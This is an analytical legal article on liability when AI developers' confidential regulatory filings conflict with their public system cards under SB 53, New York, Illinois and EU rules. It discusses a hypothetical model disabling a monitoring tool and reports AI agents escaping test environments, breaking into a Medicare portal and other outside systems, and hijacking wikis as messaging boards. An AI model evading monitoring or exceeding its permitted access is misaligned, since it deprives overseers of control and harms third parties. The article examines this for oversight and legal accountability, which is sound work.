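# Liability for inconsistent claims in confidential AI filings and public system cards

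## What developers tell regulators and what they publish

Companies that build the most capable AI models now describe them in writing to both the public and regulators. The public gets a system card, a document released with a model that describes what it can do, the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Regulators get confidential filings, such as risk summaries, incident reports and technical documentation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required both kinds of document since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules under the AI Act.

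What a developer tells a regulator in confidence can differ from what it publishes. Suppose a developer tells a regulator in March that one of its models switched off a monitoring tool while doing internal work. In April the developer releases the model with a system card that reports good monitoring results and omits the episode. Any such difference is a discrepancy, whether or not it is lawful, and the difficulty is deciding which discrepancies break the law.

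A roughly similar dispute reached a court in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised the public tightly controlled and continuously supervised experiments, but overlooked or disregarded evidence that its AI agents had broken out of the test environment. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesman replied that OpenAI had been transparent about the problem and that every major AI lab faces it. No court has ruled on these claims, and the suit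 rests on older and more general law than SB 53.

### Who has to file and publish

SB 53 covers few companies. Its definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), depend on computing power and revenue. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the duties relevant to discrepancies apply only to large frontier developers.

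Nearly all the documents concern catastrophic risk, and the term is narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
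- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A system card usually covers many subjects that do not belong in these filings, such as bias or accuracy, so much of any card cannot be compared with a filing.

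A frontier AI framework is the published document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects for it to cover, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of the developer's internal use of its models. Results for a particular model belong in the transparency report, which the developer must publish before or at the model's release.

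New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the version that the legislature first passed. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it by late March 2026 (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026. Most of its provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), and the Act sets 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit duties.

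### The documents side by side

| Document | Author | Reader | Subject | Timing | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | | | | | |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developer | Public | Method for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Public, with redactions |
| Transparency report (may be part of the system card) | Frontier developer; only large ones add risk summaries | Public | A model at release: uses, restrictions, risk assessments and results | Before or at deployment | Public, with redactions |
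| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developer | Cal OES | Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Exempt from public-records law |
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer | Cal OES | One incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Exempt from public-records law |
| **New York** | | | | | |
| Framework and transparency report | As in California | Public | As in California | As in California | Public, with redactions |
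| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Exempt from public-records law |
| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer | Same office | One incident | Within 72 hours | Exempt from public-records law |
| **Illinois** | | | | | |
| Framework and transparency report | As in California | Public | As in California | As in California; framework from 2028 | Public, with redactions |
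| Full audit report | Independent auditor | Developer | Compliance with the Act's framework and disclosure section | Yearly from 2028 | Developer keeps it |
| Redacted audit report and summary | Auditor; developer redacts and summarises | Public; the redacted report also goes to the state | Same audit | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the report | Public |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developer | State emergency management agency | As in California | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Exempt from public-records law |
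| Critical safety incident report | Frontier developer | Same agency and Attorney General | One incident | Within 72 hours | Exempt from public-records law |
| **European Union** | | | | | |
| Technical documentation | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities | Design, training, testing and evaluation results | On request; provider keeps it current | Confidential |
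| Model Report | Code of Practice signatory with a systemic-risk model | AI Office | Systemic risks and safeguards of one model | By market release, with limited room for delay | Confidential |
| Summarised Model Report | Same signatory | Public | High-level risk results and safeguards | Only where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk | Public, with removals |

Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, takes both kinds of Californian filing through one secure portal, which the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. Members of the public can also use the portal to report incidents. The office must limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 it also produces a yearly incident report containing only anonymised and aggregated information, so a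 reader could not match an incident to a particular company's system card. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, which may be the police.

New York's Act differs from California's in small ways that affect comparisons between filings and published documents. The framework must describe the developer's methods "in detail", which gives a reader more to compare with a filing. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners, offices and contacts, as in Illinois, but it contains nothing on risk. The confidentiality clause exempts internal-use risk reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422, which looks like a drafting error. The intention is clear enough, but someone making a records request might argue that the exemption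 does not cover these reports.

The Illinois Act requires the developer to publish a summary of the audit report and a redacted copy, and to send the state "a copy of the redacted report". If the state agency or the Attorney General asks for access, they also get the report with redactions. DLA Piper (2026) reads the provision the same way, but the National Law Review (2026) says, contrary to the Act, that the state receives the full report and the public a redacted summary. Because the state and the public see the same text, the relevant comparison is between that text and the unredacted copy, which the developer must keep for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. The Act does exempt from public-records requests any unredacted version "in the possession of" the state, so the drafters seem to have expected that the state might obtain one. The actual confidential filings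 in Illinois are the internal-use summaries and the incident reports.

EU rules require developers to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. Article 53 of the AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, also send the AI Office a Model Report on each such model. Measure 10.2 of the Code's safety chapter requires them to publish a summarised version only if and insofar as that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive material. The Act also requires a public summary of the content used to train a model, but this has little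 to do with dangerous capabilities. A system card released in Europe may thus be the only public account of a model's risks without being required by EU law.

### Where the documents cover the same facts

Under California's SB 53, the quarterly summaries that developers send to Cal OES cover internal use of their models, while transparency reports cover models they deploy. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, except where the main purpose is development or evaluation. A model that only the developer's own staff use will therefore appear in the summaries but not in any transparency report. The Act allows a developer to file a summary covering such a model without publishing anything about it.

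The confidential summary and the public transparency report begin to overlap when a developer uses a model internally and then releases it, as in the example of the disabled monitoring tool. A large frontier developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" that the developer carried out under its framework, and the framework must cover internal use. Read literally, these provisions require both documents to cover an internal-use assessment of the released model. One could argue instead that the transparency report need cover only the risks of release, because the legislature gave internal-use assessments a separate subdivision and a confidential channel, and found that publishing them could threaten public safety. The text of the Act does not settle the point. A cautious developer would assume that the literal reading might prevail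 and would use the redaction rule for whatever it cannot safely publish.

A confidential filing and a public system card can rely on the same facts even if they cover different legal subjects. For example, a test of whether a model can evade oversight bears on what the model might do both inside the company and for customers. If the developer draws on that test for both documents, a reader can compare the two descriptions directly. But a finding about staff access to an unreleased model might appear only in the confidential filing.

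The documents also follow different schedules. Developers submit the summaries every three months, while the transparency report is due once for each new or substantially modified model, and SB 53 imposes no general duty to update it when the developer learns more. A system card from April and a summary from September may therefore reflect different knowledge, and perhaps different versions of the model. The dates and model versions are the first things to check when comparing them.

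Incident reports overlap with public documents less often than readers might expect, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The disabled monitoring tool would be reportable on this last ground only if the model had used deception and the episode met the risk condition. Otherwise, the regulator might learn of it through a quarterly summary, or not at all.

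When an incident qualifies, the report need only give the date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. The developer may amend the report later but need not. None of the three state Acts requires a developer to publish the incident, but the published framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents. A confidential account of a failed response could therefore appear inconsistent with the public description of the procedure.

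### The system card as a statutory report

Under section 22757.12(c)(3) of the California code, a developer counts as complying with the transparency-report duty if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". New York and Illinois have the same clause. It saves developers from writing a second document, and it gives legal weight to one whose contents they used to decide for themselves.

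A large frontier developer that relies on its card in this way must include everything the statute lists. The list has seven basic items, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It also requires summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the part outside evaluators played, and the other steps taken under the framework. If any of these is missing, the developer does not have a compliant report, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty even if every sentence in the card is true. The rest of the card is voluntary, but the states' bans on false statements about catastrophic risk apply to every part of it.

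The Act also regulates redactions. A developer may redact a document that it publishes to comply with the section where this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years. These rules do not obviously apply to a finding that the developer never put into its summary. The Act also gives little guidance on how full a summary must be, so two honest summaries of one assessment could differ a good deal. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

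### No clause requires the accounts to agree

None of the three state Acts expressly requires a developer's confidential filings to match its public documents. The EU texts do not appear to either, although the Code of Practice comes closer, because its public document is by definition a shorter version of the confidential one. A discrepancy is therefore not a violation in itself. A regulator has to show that one of the documents is false, misleading or incomplete under the rule that governs that document.

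*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a scheme that trusts companies to disclose their evidence while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. Comparing a company's confidential account with its public one seems an obvious way to verify those claims. Given the law's purpose, it is a little surprising that SB 53 does not instruct anyone to make the comparison, though it provides material for one, notably by requiring redacted passages to be kept for five years.

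Illinois goes furthest. Its Act requires the risk summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". From 2028 the auditor must also report on whether the developer has substantially complied with all of Section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. A thorough auditor will therefore see both the confidential and the public accounts, except for the incident reports, which fall under Section 15 and so outside the required audit. In New York the new office can add reporting or publication requirements by rule where they would help safety and transparency. It could use that power to make developers explain any difference between the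 two accounts, but New York's Act does not oblige it to.

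## Telling a harmless difference from a misleading one

A reviewer who finds a discrepancy should classify it before considering any law. Most discrepancies have an ordinary explanation, and the type of discrepancy suggests which one to check. The examples below return to the model that switched off a monitoring tool during internal work in March and was released to the public in April.

| Kind | What differs | Example |
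|---|---|---|
| Less detail | The public document covers the same fact more briefly | The filing lists the commands that the model used to switch off the tool; the card mentions only that it did so |
| Declared redaction | The developer removes something from the public document and marks the gap | The card describes the episode but blacks out the tool's name, with a note citing cybersecurity |
| Undeclared omission | The developer leaves a fact out of the public document without any sign that it has | The card gives good monitoring results and omits the episode |
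| Different date | The documents reflect what the developer knew at different times | The developer finds the episode in its logs in June, too late for the April card, and puts it in the next filing |
| Different model version or scope | The documents cover different versions or uses of the model | The filing covers an internal version without safeguards; the card covers the released version with them |
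| Different strength of wording | The developer describes the same fact with more or less confidence | The developer calls the tool "unreliable against this model" in the filing and "generally effective" in the card |
| Flat contradiction | The two statements cannot both be true | The filing includes the March episode; in the card the developer claims that the model never interfered with monitoring |

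A discrepancy can fit more than one row, and the rows it fits don't determine whether the developer did anything wrong. An undeclared omission is often harmless, since every summary leaves things out. A flat contradiction proves that one of the documents is wrong, but the error could be in the filing. For example, an engineer may have misread a log for the filing and corrected the mistake before the card came out.

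Filings and system cards are likely to often report the same episode at different times. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes a September 2026 post in which OpenAI conceded that it had often held back examples of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend. It had waited to publish several in one report, or had added them to the system cards of newly released models. Under that practice, a regulator could read about an episode months before the public did, and the public account might appear in the card for a different model.

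### Four questions to ask in order

Once the reviewer has classified the discrepancy, four questions help to decide whether it is misleading:

1. Do both statements concern the same model version, the same use of the model and the same date?
2. Would someone who read only the public statement form a belief that the filing refutes?
3. Is the missing fact important?
4. Did the developer disclose in the public document that it had withheld something?

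If the filing and the system card cover different versions, uses or dates, the review can often stop. It should continue if the public statement is broader than the developer's evidence supports. A developer that writes "our models do not interfere with monitoring" has made a claim about every version, including the internal one in the filing.

Dates need particular care, because a developer may file a fact long after learning it. The reviewer needs to know when the episode happened, when the developer discovered it and when the card came out. If the developer discovered the March episode at once but first told the regulator in July, it already knew about the episode when it published the April card. If it discovered the episode in June, it was honest when it published the card, although it might still want to correct the card.

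The reviewer should read the card before the filing and write down in a sentence what a reader would believe, such as "the monitoring tool was running throughout the tests". The reviewer should then look in the filing for a fact that refutes that belief. A reviewer who starts with the filing already knows what the card leaves out, so every omission will look suspicious.

Whether a difference is important, or "material" in legal terms, depends on whom the statement addresses. A customer who planned to rely on similar monitoring would care that the model could switch the monitoring tool off, but the tool's name would rarely matter to anyone outside the company. A rare failure can also be material if its consequences could be severe. The exact test varies from law to law.

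A notice that a report is incomplete can stop readers from assuming that nothing else went wrong. OpenAI gave such a notice on 16 September 2026, when it published six reports of misaligned behaviour with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company described the six as an initial set that did not cover every case it knew of or the full range of severity, so readers had no reason to think that only six cases existed. A general notice does much less to stop a specific claim from misleading readers. If a developer falsely writes that its model never disabled a monitor, a line elsewhere about omitted details will not make the claim true.

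### Half-truths and pure omissions

Asking what the reader would believe distinguishes a harmless difference from a half-truth, which is a statement that is literally true but misleads because it leaves out a fact needed to understand it. Suppose a developer reports in its system card that the monitoring tool caught 98% of forbidden actions, but the calculation excludes the hours when the model had switched the tool off. The figure is accurate, yet a customer would wrongly conclude that almost nothing got past the tool.

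A pure omission leaves out information without making anything the speaker said misleading. If the card said nothing about monitoring, it would give readers no belief about monitoring that the filing could contradict. US securities law relies heavily on the distinction between pure omissions and omissions that make a statement misleading. A pure omission can still be unlawful if a statute requires disclosure of the information, as SB 53 does for the results of a large frontier developer's catastrophic-risk assessments.

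A harmless difference is harder to tell from a misleading one when the card covers a related subject. A chapter on whether the model is honest with users probably wouldn't lead readers to believe anything about monitoring tools. But a chapter called "Loss of control" that lists six tests, all passed, might well do so, because readers would expect any failure to appear under that heading.

### What SB 53 allows a developer to redact

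The redaction rule in section 22757.12(f) gives developers a lawful way to withhold information, provided that they explain the gap and keep the original.

California's permitted grounds for redaction range from trade secrets to compliance with other laws, but they do not include embarrassment or the risk of a lawsuit. A redaction must be "necessary" to protect the interest in question, so convenience is not enough. The trade-secret and cybersecurity grounds cover only the developer's own secrets and security. To hide an outside evaluator's trade secret or a weakness in a supplier's software, a developer would need one of the other grounds.

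A black bar alone does not satisfy the duty to describe and justify a redaction. A sufficient note might read: "We have removed the name and settings of a monitoring tool because they would help an attacker disable it."

The subdivision does not specify when the five-year retention period begins or require the developer to send the original to Cal OES. It is unclear whether the redaction duties extend to the voluntary chapters of a system card that also serves as the transparency report.

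It is unclear whether the rule covers findings that a developer leaves out entirely, which creates an incentive to omit findings rather than redact them. A developer that redacts a finding must explain the redaction and keep the original. Omitting the finding leaves no redaction to explain, but the developer risks making its report incomplete or misleading.

A lawful redaction can still leave a misleading sentence behind. Subdivision (e) of the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception only for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Subdivision (f) adds no exception for redacted documents. A developer could point to an accurate note as evidence of good faith, but it would still have to show that the remaining sentence was reasonable.

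Suppose the original sentence is "The tool stayed active in every test except two, in which the model disabled it." If the developer blacks out everything after "every test", the remaining words are false, even if there was a good reason for the redaction. If it blacks out only the number, readers still learn that there were exceptions. To check whether a redaction is misleading, the developer can restore the removed words and ask whether they reverse or seriously qualify the rest. If they do, it should remove the whole sentence or rewrite it in more general terms, such as "The tool stayed active in most tests. We have withheld details of the exceptions for cybersecurity reasons."

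The explanatory note can also mislead. It should describe the kind of information removed, and a developer that labels a failed test "technical configuration details" hides this.

### Delay: the Medicare portal

Delay is harder to assess than redaction because a developer that has not yet disclosed something may still intend to. OpenAI's handling of a break-in at an Australian government website shows this difficulty.

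In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out the task by itself. When it could not find the figures, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records, according to the company statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

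The break-in happened on 18 June, or 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts the 84 days from the first access, and at least 29 of them fell after OpenAI knew about the break-in.

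The same questions apply to what OpenAI told the public between 12 August and 10 September, even though Services Australia does not regulate AI and the email was not a filing under a law like SB 53.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes how the agents also entered other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the computing company Modal Labs. Sabin's account does not mention Australia. The report's scope could explain this, because the Medicare break-in there was a separate episode. The omission would be more serious if OpenAI had presented the report as a full list of the outside systems its agents had entered.

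OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and marketed it as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", as Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* noted. Readers might take this to mean that the model rarely does things its developer has not authorised. But the Medicare agent ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A reviewer would have to find out how closely the two models were related before treating the episode as evidence against the claim.

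A comment the next day is closer to a half-truth. Reuters had asked OpenAI about agents that took over a German wiki, another incident the company had not disclosed. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI had acted in good faith and had disclosed relevant incidents, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. Someone who read only that reply could reasonably believe that OpenAI was not holding back another break-in. The company could answer that "relevant" meant relevant to Hugging Face, the subject of the spokesperson's previous point. The outcome would depend on the spokesperson's exact words, which the article only paraphrases.

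According to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said it was working with dozens of regulators worldwide. The acknowledgement was a warning that earlier disclosures had been incomplete. The remark about regulators might have reassured Australian readers that their own authorities knew of anything affecting them, but OpenAI did not say so.

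OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, relaying Guardian Australia, reports criticism that OpenAI did not raise the breach at the meeting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed the affected parties much earlier.

The six reports of 16 September did not appear to mention Medicare either. Tom's Hardware attributes this to OpenAI's "Slow Track", a separate process for cases that affect third parties. OpenAI also warned that the set was incomplete, so the omission is hard to call misleading. By then the Australian government had its own reasons for wanting silence. Information Age reports that on 18 September a Services Australia official planned to seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing about the breach without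 mutual consent.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, gave a more serious account than the company's earlier private email. In the email, OpenAI reported "no evidence" that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The public statement, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. The two accounts conflict, but the email came 18 days earlier and described only what OpenAI's review had found so far. OpenAI may have found more in the meantime, or it may have used "credentials" differently in the two accounts. A reviewer should ask which explanation is correct, and should not assume that the confidential version is always more candid.

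### Why secrecy hides contradictions

Outsiders can compare the two Medicare accounts only because the private one became public. ABC News obtained the email, and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence after a senator asked for it. The public has no comparable way to get the summaries that developers send to Cal OES, because California exempts those summaries from its public-records law.

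The lack of a proven case in which a confidential filing contradicted a system card is therefore weak evidence that the two agree, because only the company and the regulator could see a conflict. Voluntary disclosure does not reliably fill this gap. CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them. The alleged contrast between OpenAI's public assurances and its private admissions became known because California's Attorney General described it in a complaint.

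## The false-statement rules in California, New York and Illinois

Once a reviewer concludes that a discrepancy would mislead a reader, the next step is to find a law it breaks. The most direct candidates are three state bans on false statements about catastrophic risk. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Their wording is almost identical, so most points about California's ban also apply to the other two.

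California's section 22757.12(e) forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about any catastrophic risk that its frontier models pose or about how it manages such risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about how it has implemented, or complied with, its frontier AI framework. Neither rule applies to a good-faith statement that was reasonable under the circumstances.

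The subdivision does not mention harm or reliance, so the state does not have to show that anyone believed the statement or lost money because of it. It does not mention intent either, but the developer's knowledge matters under the exception.

### Whose statements, and which ones

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but the ban on false claims about the framework applies only to large developers, since only they must have a framework.

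SB 53 covers only the developer's own statements, so an outside evaluator that publishes a wrong test result does not violate it. If the developer repeats the result in its system card, that is the developer's own statement, although its reliance on a competent evaluator would help show that the statement was reasonable. The Act does not specify who speaks for a company. A system card clearly counts as the company's statement, and an interview with the chief executive very probably does, but an engineer's post on a personal account is less clear.

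The Act does not define "statement", and subdivision (e) is not limited to public statements, so it seems to cover a confidential filing as well as a system card. The neighbouring provisions support this reading. The legislature used "publish" for the transparency report and "transmit" for the summaries that go to Cal OES, and it limited the redaction rule to documents a developer "publishes", but it used the wider verb "make" in the ban. The full Act, which AGORA reproduces, includes a finding that developers' reports should give "the government and the public" timely and accurate information. It also directs courts to interpret the Act liberally, in line with its purposes.

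Some evidence suggests that legislators were thinking mainly of public documents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, describes the bill's whistleblower protections as covering falsehoods in frameworks and transparency reports, which are both public. But the same analysis summarises the ban without that limit, so a developer would be safer assuming that the ban also covers its confidential filings.

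The ban would cover any materially false quarterly summary, because these summaries always concern catastrophic risk. It would also cover most materially false incident reports. An exception might be a report about a theft of model weights that led to one injury, if the developer didn't mention a larger danger in it.

This reading matters most for direct contradictions. Suppose the developer told Cal OES that its model switched off a monitoring tool, but claimed in the system card that the model never interfered with monitoring. The developer might defend the card by arguing that the filing was inaccurate. It would then be admitting a false statement to the regulator, and would need the good-faith exception for the filing.

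### The subject of the statement

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow, so many statements in a system card fall outside the ban, though a false one might still break another law. The ban covers a claim about monitoring if the developer relies on the monitoring to keep a dangerous model under control, which the developer's framework may show. If the framework lists a monitoring tool as a safeguard against loss of control, a claim about how well the tool works is a claim about managing catastrophic risk.

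A developer's statement about its model can be "about" catastrophic risk even if, as the developer might argue, the model posed no such risk. Otherwise, a developer could never break the ban by falsely denying that a risk existed, which is the most obvious thing for the ban to cover.

Claims about complying with the framework are probably easier to prove false than claims about danger. The state has to compare what the developer promised with what it did, rather than establish how dangerous the model was, which experts may dispute. But the developer writes the promises itself, and a vaguely worded framework is hard to contradict. A commitment to "monitor all internal agents at all times" gives the state much more to test than a commitment to "appropriate monitoring".

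### "Materially false or misleading"

The definition of catastrophic risk requires the risk to be material. The ban separately requires the falsehood to be material, but the Act does not define what that means. Because "materially" comes before both "false" and "misleading", it most naturally qualifies both.

A sensible test is whether the truth would have changed the intended reader's understanding of the size of the risk or the strength of the safeguards. If a developer misstates which of its teams had access to an unreleased model, Cal OES might misjudge the internal risk, while few customers would care. The difference between two failed tests and three would seldom matter to either reader, but the difference between none and two probably would.

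In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill would impose a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". The false-statement rule largely avoids this problem because it covers only "materially" false statements. The complaint has more force against the separate duty to publish and transmit compliant documents, which does not include that word. The groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the enacted law gives no such period. A prompt correction might persuade a court that a violation was less severe, but it would not undo the violation.

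Because the ban includes the word "misleading", it covers half-truths, such as the accurate 98% figure that leaves out the hours when the monitoring tool was off. A pure omission does not violate the ban, so the state would have to rely on the duty to publish a complete transparency report.

A developer that labels its system card as its SB 53 transparency report gives informed readers reason to expect a summary of every catastrophic-risk assessment that the Act requires. If the card leaves out the one assessment that went badly, the remaining results might mislead those readers, though the same results in an ordinary blog post would not.

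A court would judge the statement as of the date the developer made it, so a later discovery does not make an honest card unlawful. But if a spokesperson repeats the card's claim after the discovery, that is a new statement, made when the company knows the claim is wrong. It is unclear whether leaving the card online unchanged also counts as a new statement, which is a good reason to add a dated correction.

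### How a filing affects the good-faith exception

Earlier versions of the bill had no exception. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators added the exception along with several other amendments to address opponents' concerns.

The developer must have acted in good faith, and the statement must have been reasonable. On the ordinary meaning of the words, good faith depends on what the developer honestly believed, and reasonableness depends on whether a careful developer with the same information would have made the statement. In effect, a developer is liable for a false statement made honestly but negligently, so the state does not have to prove that the developer lied.

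The Act does not assign the burden of proof. A court would probably expect the developer to prove that the exception applies, because the exception is separate from the prohibition and the developer holds nearly all of the evidence.

A confidential filing can defeat the exception by showing what the company knew. Suppose a developer sends Cal OES a summary on 31 March that describes the disabled monitoring tool, then publishes a card on 14 April claiming that monitoring ran without interruption. The filing proves that someone at the company knew about the disabled tool two weeks before the card was published.

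The developer might reply that different teams wrote the two documents and that the card's team did not know about the episode. The Act leaves open whose good faith counts in a large company, so this might satisfy a court that the developer was honest. It would do little to show that the statement was reasonable, because a careful company would check its public claims about monitoring against what it had just reported to a regulator.

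A filing made after the card is weaker evidence of what the developer knew when it published the card. A quarterly summary might describe something the developer learned the day before or three months before. An incident report gives a narrower range, because California requires it within 15 days of discovery. If the developer files on time on 1 May, it made the discovery no earlier than 16 April, two days after it published the card. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. If the developer filed late, it may have made the discovery earlier, but a late report is itself a violation.

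A filing can also support the exception. Suppose the developer tells Cal OES in March that some log entries suggest the model interfered with the monitoring tool, that a logging fault could also explain them, and that its engineers are investigating. It writes in its system card, "We have not confirmed any case in which the model interfered with monitoring." If the engineers later confirm the interference, the dated filing is evidence that the developer was honestly unsure, which is consistent with the card's wording. The same filing would not protect the sentence "The model never interfered with monitoring", which claims more than the developer knew.

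An error that appears in both documents is also some evidence of good faith, since a developer that wanted to deceive the public would not necessarily deceive the regulator in the same way. But the match shows only that the developer was consistent. The developer would need the test records behind the figure to show that it was reasonable. If the developer told Cal OES in advance that it planned to leave an episode out of the card, that would suggest it was not hiding the episode from the authorities, but readers of the card would be just as misled.

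A developer cannot treat Cal OES's silence as approval. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but it does not expressly require it to review the quarterly summaries and gives it no role in approving system cards.

### The penalty and who can seek it

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill allowed up to $10 million. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

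Four kinds of violation can lead to the penalty:

- failing to publish or transmit a compliant document;
- making a statement that breaks subdivision (e);
- failing to report an incident as required;
- failing to comply with the developer's own framework.

The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework may have a defence for saying it complied, but the Act gives it no good-faith defence for failing to comply.

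A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no penalty under SB 53, because the penalty in section 22757.15 applies only to large frontier developers. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses have the same limit. The gap probably affects few companies, since training a model at this scale is expensive, and it may be deliberate. The three industry groups objected more broadly to lighter treatment for small developers, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model.

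The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, so a developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. On the natural reading, the state could penalise false statements it makes from 2027 on, but not those it made in 2026.

Only the California Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though a customer, competitor or campaign group that finds a false statement can complain to the Attorney General. An employee can sue over retaliation for reporting a violation, but that claim does not lead to a penalty for the false statement. SB 53 also leaves other laws in place. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI, for example, relies on a general ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

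### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over these rules began within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk category in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI classifies risks and what safeguards each level needs. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53 in the legislature, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

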